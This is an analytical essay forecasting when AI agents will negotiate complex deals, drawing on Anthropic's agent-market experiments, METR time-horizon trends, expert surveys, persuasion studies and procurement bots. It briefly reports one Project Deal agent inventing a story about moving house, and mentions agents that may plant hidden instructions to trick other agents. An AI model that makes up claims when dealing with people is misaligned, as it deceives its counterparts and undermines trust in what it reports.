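Anthropic's Project Deal involved real goods, whereas the students negotiated over invented jobs and properties. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to bargain. Each person's agent received $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system for a week, and they couldn't ask the people they represented for advice or approval. They listed over 500 items and agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, after which the employees met and handed over the goods.

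This shows that agents can find a counterpart, agree a price and close a deal without help, at least among colleagues and for deals of about $20. Some results were odd. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving house.

A second experiment, which the participants didn't know about, was more useful for forecasting. The researchers ran the market four times. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model at the time, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable. Opus agents closed about two more deals each. When the same item was sold by Opus in one run and Haiku in the other, the Opus seller got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken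 folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

People barely noticed the difference, rating the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4, the midpoint, meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what they got from Opus and 11 preferred Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices after the researchers adjusted for the higher asking prices set by the people who gave those instructions.

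Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed in September with a more controlled design. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for one they would like. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, 201 people took part. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they liked.

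The researchers then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents did 0.02 better than considerate ones, while agents running on Opus did 0.12 better than agents running on Haiku. The choice of model therefore mattered about six times as much as the instructions. Clubic adds that the considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so the instructions changed how the agents behaved but didn't change the results very much.

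This score measures how well an agent did according to Claude's own ranking of the books for its principal. Participants had also ranked ten books themselves, and Claude's order agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, where guessing would agree on about half. An agent that gains 0.12 by Claude's ranking may well have gained less by its principal's own. Anthropic says the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their principals, rather than because they traded badly.

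An optimist would find this encouraging. A five-minute chat gives an agent very little information, and an agent negotiating a drug licence could question the company's scientists and board for months. If poor information is the main problem, asking more questions should help. But a wrong guess about a book does little harm, and people usually know which novel they'd like. A drug company's directors may disagree about how much a payment now is worth compared with a larger one later.

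### Does a better model negotiate better?

Both Anthropic experiments matter to the five-year view mainly because they suggest that generally better models negotiate better, even without special training in bargaining. If that holds, forecasters can predict negotiating ability from trends in general ability, without waiting for a long record of negotiation scores.

The evidence for this is decent but not overwhelming. The Anthropic experiments compared a large model, Opus, with a small one of about the same date, Haiku, rather than this year's best model with last year's. PieArena does compare generations, with mixed results. GPT-5 was well ahead of GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-5 at creating value in the job-offer exercise. The Anthropic experiments also had no human negotiators, so they don't show whether Opus would do better or worse than the employees would have done for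 themselves.

Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. It sells these models, charges more for the larger ones, and according to Realtid is preparing a stock market listing with AI agents at the centre of its strategy. The finding that customers do better with the more powerful model is convenient for the company, but it also published the less flattering findings, including that customers may not be able to tell the difference.

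### METR's time horizon

The trend half of the argument relies on work by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has each AI model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

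P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, P(*t*) is the model's chance of success, and *b* controls how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 0.8.

The horizon refers to how long a task takes a skilled person. A model with a 16-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take that person two working days. The model may finish the task in one hour, and may never work for 16 hours at a stretch.

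In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. (METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth, which hardly changes the doubling time.) Since 2019, the doubling time has been closer to seven months. More recent estimates are shorter. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the doubling time at 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. Four months is therefore a sensible doubling time for a fast version of the trend, and seven months for a slow one.

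In May 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gave the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough, so the extrapolation starts at the limit of what METR can reliably measure.

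### A negotiation of 500 working hours

To use this trend, a forecaster needs to estimate how many working hours a complex negotiation takes. Suppose it takes 500, which is about twelve and a half weeks of full-time work for one person, or one day a week for a little over a year. This figure is an assumption, but it seems reasonable for the lead negotiator on a licence.

Going from 16 hours to 500 is a 31-fold increase, or almost exactly five doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 20 months, until January 2028. Reaching 500 hours from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours takes a little over seven doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 51 months, until August 2030. The table also shows the dates for a negotiation that takes ten times as long.

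| Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | Doubling time | 500 hours | 5,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours | 4 months | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 50% | 16 hours | 7 months | April 2029 | March 2031 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 4 months | October 2028 | December 2029 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 7 months | August 2030 | August 2032 |

The last column, for 5,000 hours, applies to larger deals, such as the power plant, where the seller's team had 16 people. It is also useful to forecasters who think negotiation is harder for AI than software work is. If a model's horizon in negotiation were a tenth of its horizon in software but grew at the same rate, AI would become able to conduct a 500-hour negotiation on the dates in the 5,000-hour column.

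A tenfold mistake about difficulty therefore shifts the forecast by only 13 to 23 months, which is the main strength of the five-year argument. Suppose somebody accepts a doubling time of seven months and an 80% success rate but doesn't expect AI negotiators until January 2042. If difficulty alone explained the later date, they would have to believe that the 500-hour negotiation is almost 800,000 times harder for AI than a software task of the same length. Hardly anyone believes that, so people who give dates in the 2040s must think instead that the trend will slow down, or that it measures something that a long negotiation doesn't depend on.

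Both are possible. The calculation assumes that growth continues at its current rate for another five to seven doublings, and that the 80% horizon grows as quickly as the 50% horizon. It also assumes that hours of human work are a fair measure of difficulty in both fields, even though a model can test its code and try again, while a negotiator can't take back a disclosure. If some of the skills a negotiator needs aren't improving with the software horizon at all, further doublings won't produce them.

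The trend could also speed up. METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since the start of 2024, and at that rate it would reach 500 hours in July 2027.

### Why 2031 and not 2028

The earliest dates in the table are for a system that fails half the time. No company would let it negotiate a licence worth $50m. An 80% success rate isn't much better, since one deal in five would still go wrong.

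METR's curve gives a rough idea of how much longer greater reliability would take. The two horizons from May 2026 imply that *b* is about 0.84, so the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 1.2 hours. Reaching 500 hours from there would take nearly nine doublings, until April 2029 on the fast trend or June 2031 on the slow one. Requiring a 95% success rate moves those dates to September 2029 and March 2032.

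The slow trend therefore gives a date around 2031 for a fairly high standard. This doesn't require an intelligence explosion, or even that the faster growth of the past two years continues. Requiring 90% success on a 5,000-hour negotiation gives a range from May 2030 to May 2033, with 2031 still near the middle. These figures are less certain than the ones in the table, because they depend on the shape of the curve as well as on a 50% horizon that METR reports only as a minimum. If the true horizon is higher, *b* is lower, and very high reliability is further away than estimated here.

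An AI negotiator may not need to be this reliable by itself. The team selling the power plant had specialists and senior managers behind it, and a company could have similar people check an AI system's work. Lawyers on both sides would read the contract, and the board would see the terms before anything became binding. With those checks, a system that got most of a negotiation right and asked for help at sensible moments could be useful well before it reached 90%.

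Companies are already working on AI agents that negotiate. Realtid and Clubic, both citing the *Financial Times*, report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers push for their clients while keeping the outcome reasonable. The company is considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of other agents, some of which may try to trick it with hidden instructions. One idea is for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and rules. Clubic also reports that personal agents in the United States already negotiate their users' bills with customer service departments.

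Negotiating a phone bill is much simpler than negotiating a drug licence, but these reports weaken one possible reason for expecting a much later date, that nobody would bother to build the product. Anthropic's interest also suggests that the firms that know the models best think agents will soon need rules for bargaining, although these firms have an obvious reason to say so.

A 2031 forecast could be right about the ability even if no AI has completed an 18-month licence negotiation by the end of that year. Doublings shorten the wait for a capable system, but they don't make a regulator or the other company's board respond faster. A system that became good enough in August 2030 and immediately started such a negotiation would finish in February 2032.

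## The view that it will take fifteen to twenty-five years

People who give a date between 2041 and 2051 can accept that AI will soon complete software projects that take a person weeks, but they think a long negotiation requires more. The negotiator on the drug licence has to follow the science, remember what the buyer hinted at last spring, notice that a polite answer was a refusal, know when to call the board, and think of a way round a deadlock. If AI is excellent at four of these and poor at the fifth, the deal can still fail, so the date depends on whichever ability comes last. On this view, AI will conduct complex negotiations at about the time it can do most other professional work. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts that at 2050, assuming it happens this century.

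### What panellists expect to be missing

Panellists gave written reasons for expecting slow progress in an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters considered seven weaknesses of AI systems and predicted what share of the panel's experts would still call each one serious at the end of 2030. The questions did not cover negotiation, and 2030 is well before the 2040s. But anyone who expects a weakness to last beyond 2030, and thinks only a new kind of system will fix it, has a reason to give a late date.

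Metacognition, or knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, had the worst forecast. Experts predicted that 55% of the panel would still call it serious. Panellists wrote that models "don't know what they don't know", so they fail to correct themselves or to defer to someone better informed. One saw no way to fix this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In the power-plant deal, a system with poor metacognition might have written a confident answer of its own instead of consulting the supply-chain expert whose help the seller needed.

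Experts expected half the panel to still worry about whether AI can generalise, or cope with situations unlike those in its training. A mild example of such a situation is when the co-investor joined the power-plant talks near the end.

Memory worried them much less, at 20%, which is surprising given how long these negotiations last. Most panellists thought that engineers would solve it, though some doubted that a system would soon work "continuously over years like a human expert". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores models on human mental abilities, treats long-term memory as a critical deficit of current systems. It gives GPT-4 an overall score of 27% and GPT-5 57%. A straight line through those two scores would reach 100% in early 2029, which hardly supports a date in the 2040s. But people who expect a late date care about the weakest ability, which may improve little even as the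 average rises quickly.

Some panellists called the limitations "intrinsically interlinked" and concluded that AI needs entirely new architectures. This could delay AI negotiators or bring them forward. Suppose a negotiator needs five abilities, and each has a 70% chance of being good enough by 2035. The chance of having all five is 17% (0.7⁵) if they develop independently, but 70% if one breakthrough would deliver them all. So people who think the limitations share a cause should expect a long wait only if they also think that cause will be hard to fix.

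Some people in the field share these doubts too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. The median expert in the panel's first three surveys expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029.

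### Ten stages at 95%

Even if AI acquires all the necessary abilities, it may take a long time to use them reliably. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises interviews with experts about what still stands between AI and most office work. The institute mostly chose people who think that further scaling of language models will be enough, so the list of obstacles doesn't come from sceptics. The experts pointed out that small errors over many steps can add up to a large failure. They also said that skills improve faster when a computer can check answers at once, because developers can use the results to train the model. The effects of a strategic decision may take years to appear and be hard to trace to any one choice. A model's code can be tested thousands of times in a day, but it may not be clear how well a model drafted a milestone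 clause in a drug-licensing contract until the drug succeeds or fails.

Suppose a negotiation has ten stages and the system handles each one acceptably 95% of the time. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In general, with *n* stages and a success rate of *p* at each, the overall success rate is *P* = *pⁿ*, so reaching a given *P* requires *p* = *P*^(1/*n*). To succeed 90% of the time overall, the system needs a success rate of 0.9^(1/10), or about 99%, at each stage, which means cutting its failures there from 5% to about 1%. To succeed 99% of the time, it has to cut them to about 0.1%.

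How long that takes depends on how quickly errors become rarer, and no one has measured that rate for negotiation. If the failure rate at each stage is 5% in December 2026 and halves every three years, the overall success rate reaches 90% in the autumn of 2033 and 99% in late 2043. Compounding errors therefore delay the date until the 2040s only if improvement is slow and the standard is very strict.

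Multiplying the stages' success rates is exact if 95% means the chance of getting a stage right when every earlier stage has gone well. The usual objection, that stages aren't independent, doesn't apply in that case. But a test of a single stage doesn't measure that chance, because the system starts from a clean brief that somebody else wrote. In a real negotiation, it starts from its own notes and any concessions it made earlier, and may do worse.

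Failures can also cluster in the same deals, which raises the overall success rate. If a system completely misunderstands one deal in twenty and handles the other nineteen perfectly, it fails each stage 5% of the time but still succeeds in 95% of deals. At the other extreme, if no deal goes wrong at more than one stage, ten stages with a 5% failure rate spoil half of all deals. Over ten stages, a 95% success rate at each stage is therefore compatible with an overall rate anywhere from 50% to 95%.

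If a lawyer or the board notices a mistake, the negotiator can also often repair it before anyone signs. The table shows how repairs affect the ten-stage example, assuming failures are independent.

| Mistakes repaired before signature | Failures left at each stage | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 60% |
| Half | 2.5% | 78% |
| Four in five | 1% | 90% |
| Nineteen in twenty | 0.25% | 98% |

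Correcting four out of five mistakes helps as much as making 80% fewer, and may be much easier. But some mistakes can't be corrected, such as disclosing too much at the start or leaving a loophole that nobody notices until years after signing. If mistakes can't be corrected in three of the ten stages, a system that gets each stage right 95% of the time will still succeed only 86% of the time (0.95³), even if it corrects every mistake in the other seven.

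METR's time horizons depend on whether a model completes a whole software task, and software tasks also have many steps, so the horizons already include the effect of compounding errors. Someone who lowers the software trend because errors compound counts the same difficulty twice. The better argument for a late date is that mistakes are harder to detect in a negotiation than in code.

Researchers could test this by running each stage separately, then the whole negotiation, and comparing the overall success rate with the product of the stage rates. If stages with 95% success rates led to about 60% overall, multiplying the rates would be a good guide. A result near 90% would mean that the system repairs most of its mistakes or that its failures cluster in the same negotiations, and one far below 60% would suggest that early mistakes cause later ones. To tell the two explanations for a high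 result apart, researchers could plant a mistake, such as a payment clause that omits back-up compounds, and count how often the system finds it before the contract is signed.

### The unsolved problems of 2017

In 2017, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues wrote in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* that an autonomous negotiator must manage without help, be free to choose its own course, and work well with its user. They found software that did each of these, "just not all at the same time". They didn't give a date, but they thought even renewing a phone contract was beyond the agents of the day. Personal agents in the United States now reportedly haggle over their users' bills, so part of the problem has become easier.

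Baarslag and colleagues began their list of open problems with how an agent learns what its principal wants. The agent had to choose the most useful question and the right moment to ask it, because people tire of answering. It also needed a formal description of the issues, which ordinary users couldn't write, so they expected companies to need modelling experts. People also judge a deal by more than its terms, and care whether they lost face, whether the other side listened, and whether the relationship will last.

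Language models have helped most with the description. In Anthropic's trading experiments, a short conversation replaced the expert's formal model. The models have helped less with accuracy, and Claude's guesses about people's taste in books were not much better than chance.

The next problem was negotiating over the long term. Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can trade a concession now for one later, which gives them more ways to help each other than a single negotiation over price. But neither knows exactly what it will need later, so promises are hard to value. What the principal wants can also change over weeks or months, and an agent that doesn't check will keep pursuing outdated goals. If the biotechnology company raises money halfway through the licence talks, it may stop caring about the upfront payment and want a larger milestone payment. A language model can pick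 up that change from a single email, but somebody has to send the email or the model has to ask without being prompted. Anthropic's markets were too short to test this, so they give little reason to think language models have solved it.

The last problem was trust. Baarslag and colleagues wanted an agent to do most of the bargaining, bring possible agreements back to its user, and explain the risks in ordinary words. Language models can write such explanations easily, but users may not be able to judge the agent, since the people in Project Deal mostly couldn't tell when they had the weaker model.

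### The forecast about foreign ministries

A forecast about diplomats also points to the 2040s. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center, quoted in fp21's newsletter article *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, predicts that AI could reduce the staff of foreign ministries "to a bare minimum" within fifteen to twenty years. The article treats this as a warning to diplomats that "AI is coming for your job".

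The quotation comes from *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) by Pavel Slunkin, a former diplomat who had recently completed a master's degree at Harvard. The centre notes that the views are his own. He gives no source or calculation for the fifteen to twenty years, which run from December 2025 to between 2040 and 2045. Earlier in the report, he writes that by some estimates AGI is unlikely to replace people in most work before 2040–45. For that he cites an interview with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, although its title, "AGI is still 30 years away", suggests a date nearer 2055. His staffing forecast looks like the AGI date applied to foreign ministries. If so, the two forecasts are not separate evidence for the 2040s.

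Slunkin also meant something milder than the quotation suggests. In his next sentence, he writes that, for now, AI "remains a tool in their hands". The cuts he describes are mostly in consular paperwork and translation. He calls negotiation the most complex of a diplomat's functions and thinks it will probably be the hardest to replace entirely. It requires subject knowledge, languages, creativity, and the ability to read emotion and detect deceit, and diplomats also have to bargain with their own side and get decisions approved. By his reasoning, negotiators would be among the few people left in the ministry, so his forecast implies that AI would take over their work after the early 2040s, if at all.

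The number of diplomats would be a poor way to check this. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the age of AI agents* claims that three diplomats with well-configured agents can do work that used to require fifteen. A ministry could therefore lose four-fifths of its diplomats while people still did all the negotiating. Staff numbers can also fall for political reasons. According to the Harvard Gazette's *A new diplomacy for 21st century as economic, political, tech power shifts* (2026), the US State Department has cut its staff by 20%, and the share of career diplomats among its ambassadors has fallen from 70% to 17% since 2025.

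### Have these forecasters been too cautious?

The main objection to a date in the 2040s is that people who reason this way have recently underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that its median expert appears to be "substantially underestimating" progress. On one hard programming test, a model had matched the panel's forecast for the end of 2030 before the Institute published the results.

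Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more favorable picture of forecasters' accuracy. Most of the median forecasts it checked were about right, and the clear exception was a cybersecurity test on which AI did much better than expected. The paper's explanation is that some forecasters had said the test looked hard, without extending the existing trend or explaining how the difficulty led to their number. People who list what AI can't yet do and then give a date in the 2040s risk the same mistake, because they can't tell from the list how long each item will take.

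The dates in surveys of AI researchers have also moved consistently earlier, as Sarma and colleagues note. A forecaster who expects the next survey to continue that shift should move their own date part of the way now.

People who expect a late date can fairly reply that these mistakes concern benchmarks, which mostly contain short problems with checkable answers. Being wrong about a programming test doesn't show that they're wrong about judgement over a two-year deal. But this defence leaves them with no measured trend to support the 2040s. They must rely on their sense of how fast difficult things get done, which was wrong about the benchmarks. The panellists could be right that today's models are bad at recognising their own limits and still be wrong by ten years about how long that will last.

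## The view that it will take thirty years or never happen

People who expect AI negotiators to take thirty years or never arrive usually hold some version of the view that negotiating is partly a role people give one another. A negotiator vouches for their own side, takes the blame for concessions and commits the organisation, and the other party has to be willing to deal with them. On this view, making AI more skilled does little to bring the date closer. A company could own an AI system that bargains better than any of its staff and still send a person to the talks.

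People who hold this view often mix up three claims: that AI cannot negotiate, that laws and rules will not allow it to, and that principals and counterparts will not want it to. Only the first contradicts a forecast of capable AI negotiators by 2031.

### Negotiation as a barrier to automation

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) is the best-known academic version of the view that AI cannot negotiate. Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations, and treated negotiation and persuasion as two of the skills that would hold computers back.

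Frey and Osborne took their data from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates occupations on the abilities and working conditions they involve. They picked nine ratings to represent three things that were hard for machines: handling objects in awkward places, being creative, and dealing with people. The four ratings for dealing with people were negotiation (which O\*NET defines as "Bringing others together and trying to reconcile differences"), persuasion, social perceptiveness, and caring for others.

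With a group of machine-learning researchers, they then labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. A statistical model learned from these examples how the nine ratings related to the labels, and applied the pattern to every occupation. It gave each one a score *f*, with similar scores for jobs that had similar ratings, and turned the score into a probability:

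P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of −3.5 gives about 3%. To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled jobs and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the automatable one higher about nine times in ten.

Purchasing managers had a probability of 3%, lawyers 3.5%, and arbitrators and mediators 6%. The average negotiation rating was 44 among occupations with a probability below 30% and 30 among those above 70%.

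These numbers reflect what a group of researchers believed in 2013 at least as much as they measure anything about negotiation. The researchers had already labelled lawyers 0, so the low figure for lawyers partly repeats their own judgment. The low-risk jobs also scored much higher on originality (51 against 32), which makes it hard to tell how much of their low risk comes from negotiating. And because a label of 1 required computers to do every task, purchasing managers could score 3% even if software could do the negotiating and leave the rest to a person.

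Frey and Osborne thought jobs that need a lot of social intelligence were unlikely to be automated "over the next decade or two", a period that ends between 2023 and 2033, so they didn't predict "never" either. They deliberately left regulation and public acceptance out of their forecast. One of their reasons for doubt was that computers struggled with social interaction even in plain text, and that reason is much weaker now.

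### AI against debating champions

The strongest evidence against a persuasion barrier is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. It reports four experiments in which humans or AI systems tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

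The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Then 43 of the debaters had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still moved people 4.1 points further than they did.

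The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words per message in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the AI had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage disappeared, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI seems to have won by supplying more information rather than by reading people better.

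The AI's win still counts, because nobody has to slow an AI down in practice. In the fourth experiment, AI also increased donations to Save the Children, compared with a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, though each participant had only £1 to give. So the need to persuade people in text no longer seems likely to keep AI out of complex negotiations until the 2040s.

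But a licence buyer has its own scientists and lawyers and months to check 37 claims, while survey participants had a quarter of an hour. In the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, but putting quantity ahead of accuracy would be dangerous in due diligence. The effects also faded over five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders, the last of which was indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that their results may not apply to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

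The researchers also didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would knowingly accept a machine as a negotiator, which matters for the "never" view. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. Disclosure may therefore matter less than diplomats suppose, though reading a message is a much smaller commitment than entering a ten-year partnership with its sender.

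### Trust and blame

Diplomats who reject AI negotiators tend to raise trust first. Mahvash Siddiqui, a US diplomat, writes in the American Foreign Service Association's *AI Should Assist, Not Replace, U.S. Diplomats* that AI "cannot replicate trust". The NYU Center on International Cooperation thinks an AI agent can report what every delegation said but not what they meant or left unsaid. Delcker's *Where AI Can Replace Diplomats—and Where It Shouldn't* (2023) quotes a German diplomat who says the work consists of empathy, personal relationships and new solutions to unprecedented problems, and who adds, "I can't envision machines doing that."

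These are weaker than they sound as claims about ability. Slunkin counts reading emotions among the hard parts of the job, but also suggests that future models trained on video may learn to read faces and small bodily reactions during talks and report these to the human negotiator. Delcker himself points to Cicero, Meta's AI system for playing the board game Diplomacy. It scored more than double the human average online, and only one of its 82 opponents voiced a suspicion that it wasn't human. In the charity experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

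The trust argument is stronger when it is about what the negotiator stands to lose. A sales manager who tells a customer, off the record, that the board will accept a later delivery date is risking their own reputation, because the customer will remember if it turns out to be false, and the manager may need that customer again in another job. An AI system has no career to damage, so its hints are only as credible as the company's reputation makes them. That reputation usually counts for a lot, and the buyer of a drug licence relies on the contract far more than on the person who negotiated it. But a deadlock sometimes ends because two people can tell each other things their organisations couldn't say officially.

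A separate objection concerns accountability. Zia and Waks (2025), in *Rethinking Diplomatic Negotiations in the Age of AI*, argue that negotiators must justify their positions to their counterparts and to people at home, and that unexplained machine output cannot replace that justification. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any concession, but it may not describe how the model reached its decision. Assigning blame is harder. If a minister gives up fishing rights, parliament can demand a resignation, but switching off a program would not satisfy anyone.

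But the minister who sent the program can also resign. Accountability requires a responsible person somewhere above the negotiator, and human negotiators already have one. Zia and Waks expect "augmented diplomacy", in which AI assists and people make the final decisions. If AI's assistance grew to include most of the talking, the arrangement would resemble the one in the power-plant deal.

Even mild reluctance to deal with a machine could cancel out an AI's advantage in skill. The licence that pays $100m on approval, for example, gives the seller an expected surplus of $30m. If a human negotiator has a 60% chance of closing the deal, sending that person is worth $18m on average. An AI that would secure 10% more, or $33m, has to close at least 54.5% of the time to match that. If using the AI lowers the chance of closing by more than about 5.5 percentage points, the seller should send the person.

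### Contracts that software already negotiates

Some firms already let software negotiate with their suppliers, which is the best available test of whether companies will delegate negotiations and counterparts will cooperate. Walmart has over 100,000 suppliers. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than better terms were worth. Walmart brought in a chatbot from Pactum that negotiates by text with a person at the supplier. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that it handles payment terms and price discounts.

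According to Packative, a packaging business that cites the same article, Walmart hoped to close deals with 20% of the 89 suppliers in the pilot within three months, and closed deals with 64%, or about 57 of them. Walmart then improved the scripts and extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, where it closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached.

A closing rate shows that suppliers will sign, but not that Walmart got good terms. The usual figure for the gains comes from Pactum's chief executive, who said in Fortune (2021) that a large customer like Walmart gains 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each deal. He sells the software, so I'd want an outside audit before relying on that range.

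The suppliers' reactions were mixed. One manufacturer's president contrasted the chatbot with meetings, where he doesn't always get the questions in advance, but several suppliers would still have preferred to negotiate face to face. Thunderbird, a business school with a teaching case on Walmart and the shipping company Maersk, also describes difficulty maintaining supplier relationships. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* explains that firms' own buyers often reject these tools too, because they regard negotiation as their specialty and worry about being replaced. Diplomats who say that AI can't replace them have a similar interest, so there is reason to treat their claims as cautiously as an AI company's claims about its agents.

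Firms differ in how much authority they give the software. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the university's logistics researchers, describes three arrangements:

| Firm | What the software negotiates | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walmart | Replenishment terms for low-margin goods that it buys often | Nobody, within limits set beforehand |
| Maersk | Prices with its suppliers | A human expert approves the final agreement |
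| Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom | Maintenance and operations contracts | People share control of a semi-autonomous system |

At Maersk, the software got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, but the company still required human approval. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) stresses that the terms of such deals are binding, while the rules on how much authority to give the software have not kept up.

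Some companies already let software commit them to contracts, and some suppliers already bargain with it. But skeptics can fairly reply that much of this software took over contracts nobody had been negotiating, so it only had to do better than a standard form and didn't need to be more skilled or more trusted than a human buyer. The drug licence is different because a good negotiator costs very little compared with $50m, so the seller doesn't need to save that money.

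### Mandates and the law

A mandate for a long negotiation is much harder to write in advance than a limit on a discount, because the principal can't foresee everything that will come up. Anthropic's consultations with law firms, which the Financial Times reported on 18 October 2026 in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*, concern a simpler version of this problem. NDTV Profit's summary of the report attributes the information to two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking and says the company declined to comment. It mentions negotiations over product prices, customer service disputes and salary offers, all far smaller than a drug licence.

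Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares the signed document that Anthropic has considered to a mandate in French law, which lets a representative act in someone's name, but only within the powers that person has granted. An AI agent isn't a person, so the law doesn't obviously apply. In April, Anthropic said that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers have also suggested certifying agents, much as brokers must pass licensing exams, and testing whether an agent has understood its client.

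A sensible rule is for an agent to consult its user whenever the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the cost of asking. The loophole over back-up compounds would cost the licence seller an expected $15m. If the agent thinks there's a 5% chance that its clause contains the loophole, the expected loss is $750,000, and it should ask a lawyer. Even at 0.1%, the expected loss is $15,000, which would pay for many hours of checking. On a large deal, even a very reliable agent should therefore keep consulting its user. A human negotiator should do the same, so an agent that asks frequent questions can still be conducting the negotiation.

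The missing law matters most when an agent exceeds its instructions and the other side wants to hold the principal to the deal. A cautious counterpart can avoid that risk by asking for a human signature. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties expects a state's representative to be a person, but it also lets a state confirm an act afterwards if the person who performed it had no authority. States could therefore let a program do the bargaining and have a minister sign, so the law could delay AI signatures for decades without delaying AI negotiation for nearly as long.

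Andrew Moore, of the Center for a New American Security, says in WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* that AIs might eventually start a negotiation themselves and leave people to "hash out the final pieces". Those pieces are often the hardest, so people would still do much of the difficult work.

### Which claim each author makes

None of these authors predicts that AI will take about thirty years to conduct complex negotiations. The survey date of 2116, for machines able to do every occupation, is of little help because it doesn't account for whether people would accept those machines.

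| Who | What they expect or want | Claim | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frey and Osborne | Jobs that need much social intelligence stay with people | Cannot yet | Until 2023–2033 |
| Slunkin | Negotiation is the diplomatic function that AI will find hardest to replace entirely | Cannot yet, and approval procedures get in the way | None for negotiation |
| NYU Center on International Cooperation | Political judgement and relationships stay human | Cannot | None |
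| Siddiqui, in AFSA | AI should assist diplomats and not replace them | Cannot, and should not | None, implies never |
| Delcker | People keep the final say, even if AI learns the most intricate tasks | Should not | None |
| Zia and Waks | AI assists and people decide | Will not be asked to decide | None |
| Moore, in WBHM | AI opens the talks and people finish them | Will be asked to do part of it | "Eventually" |

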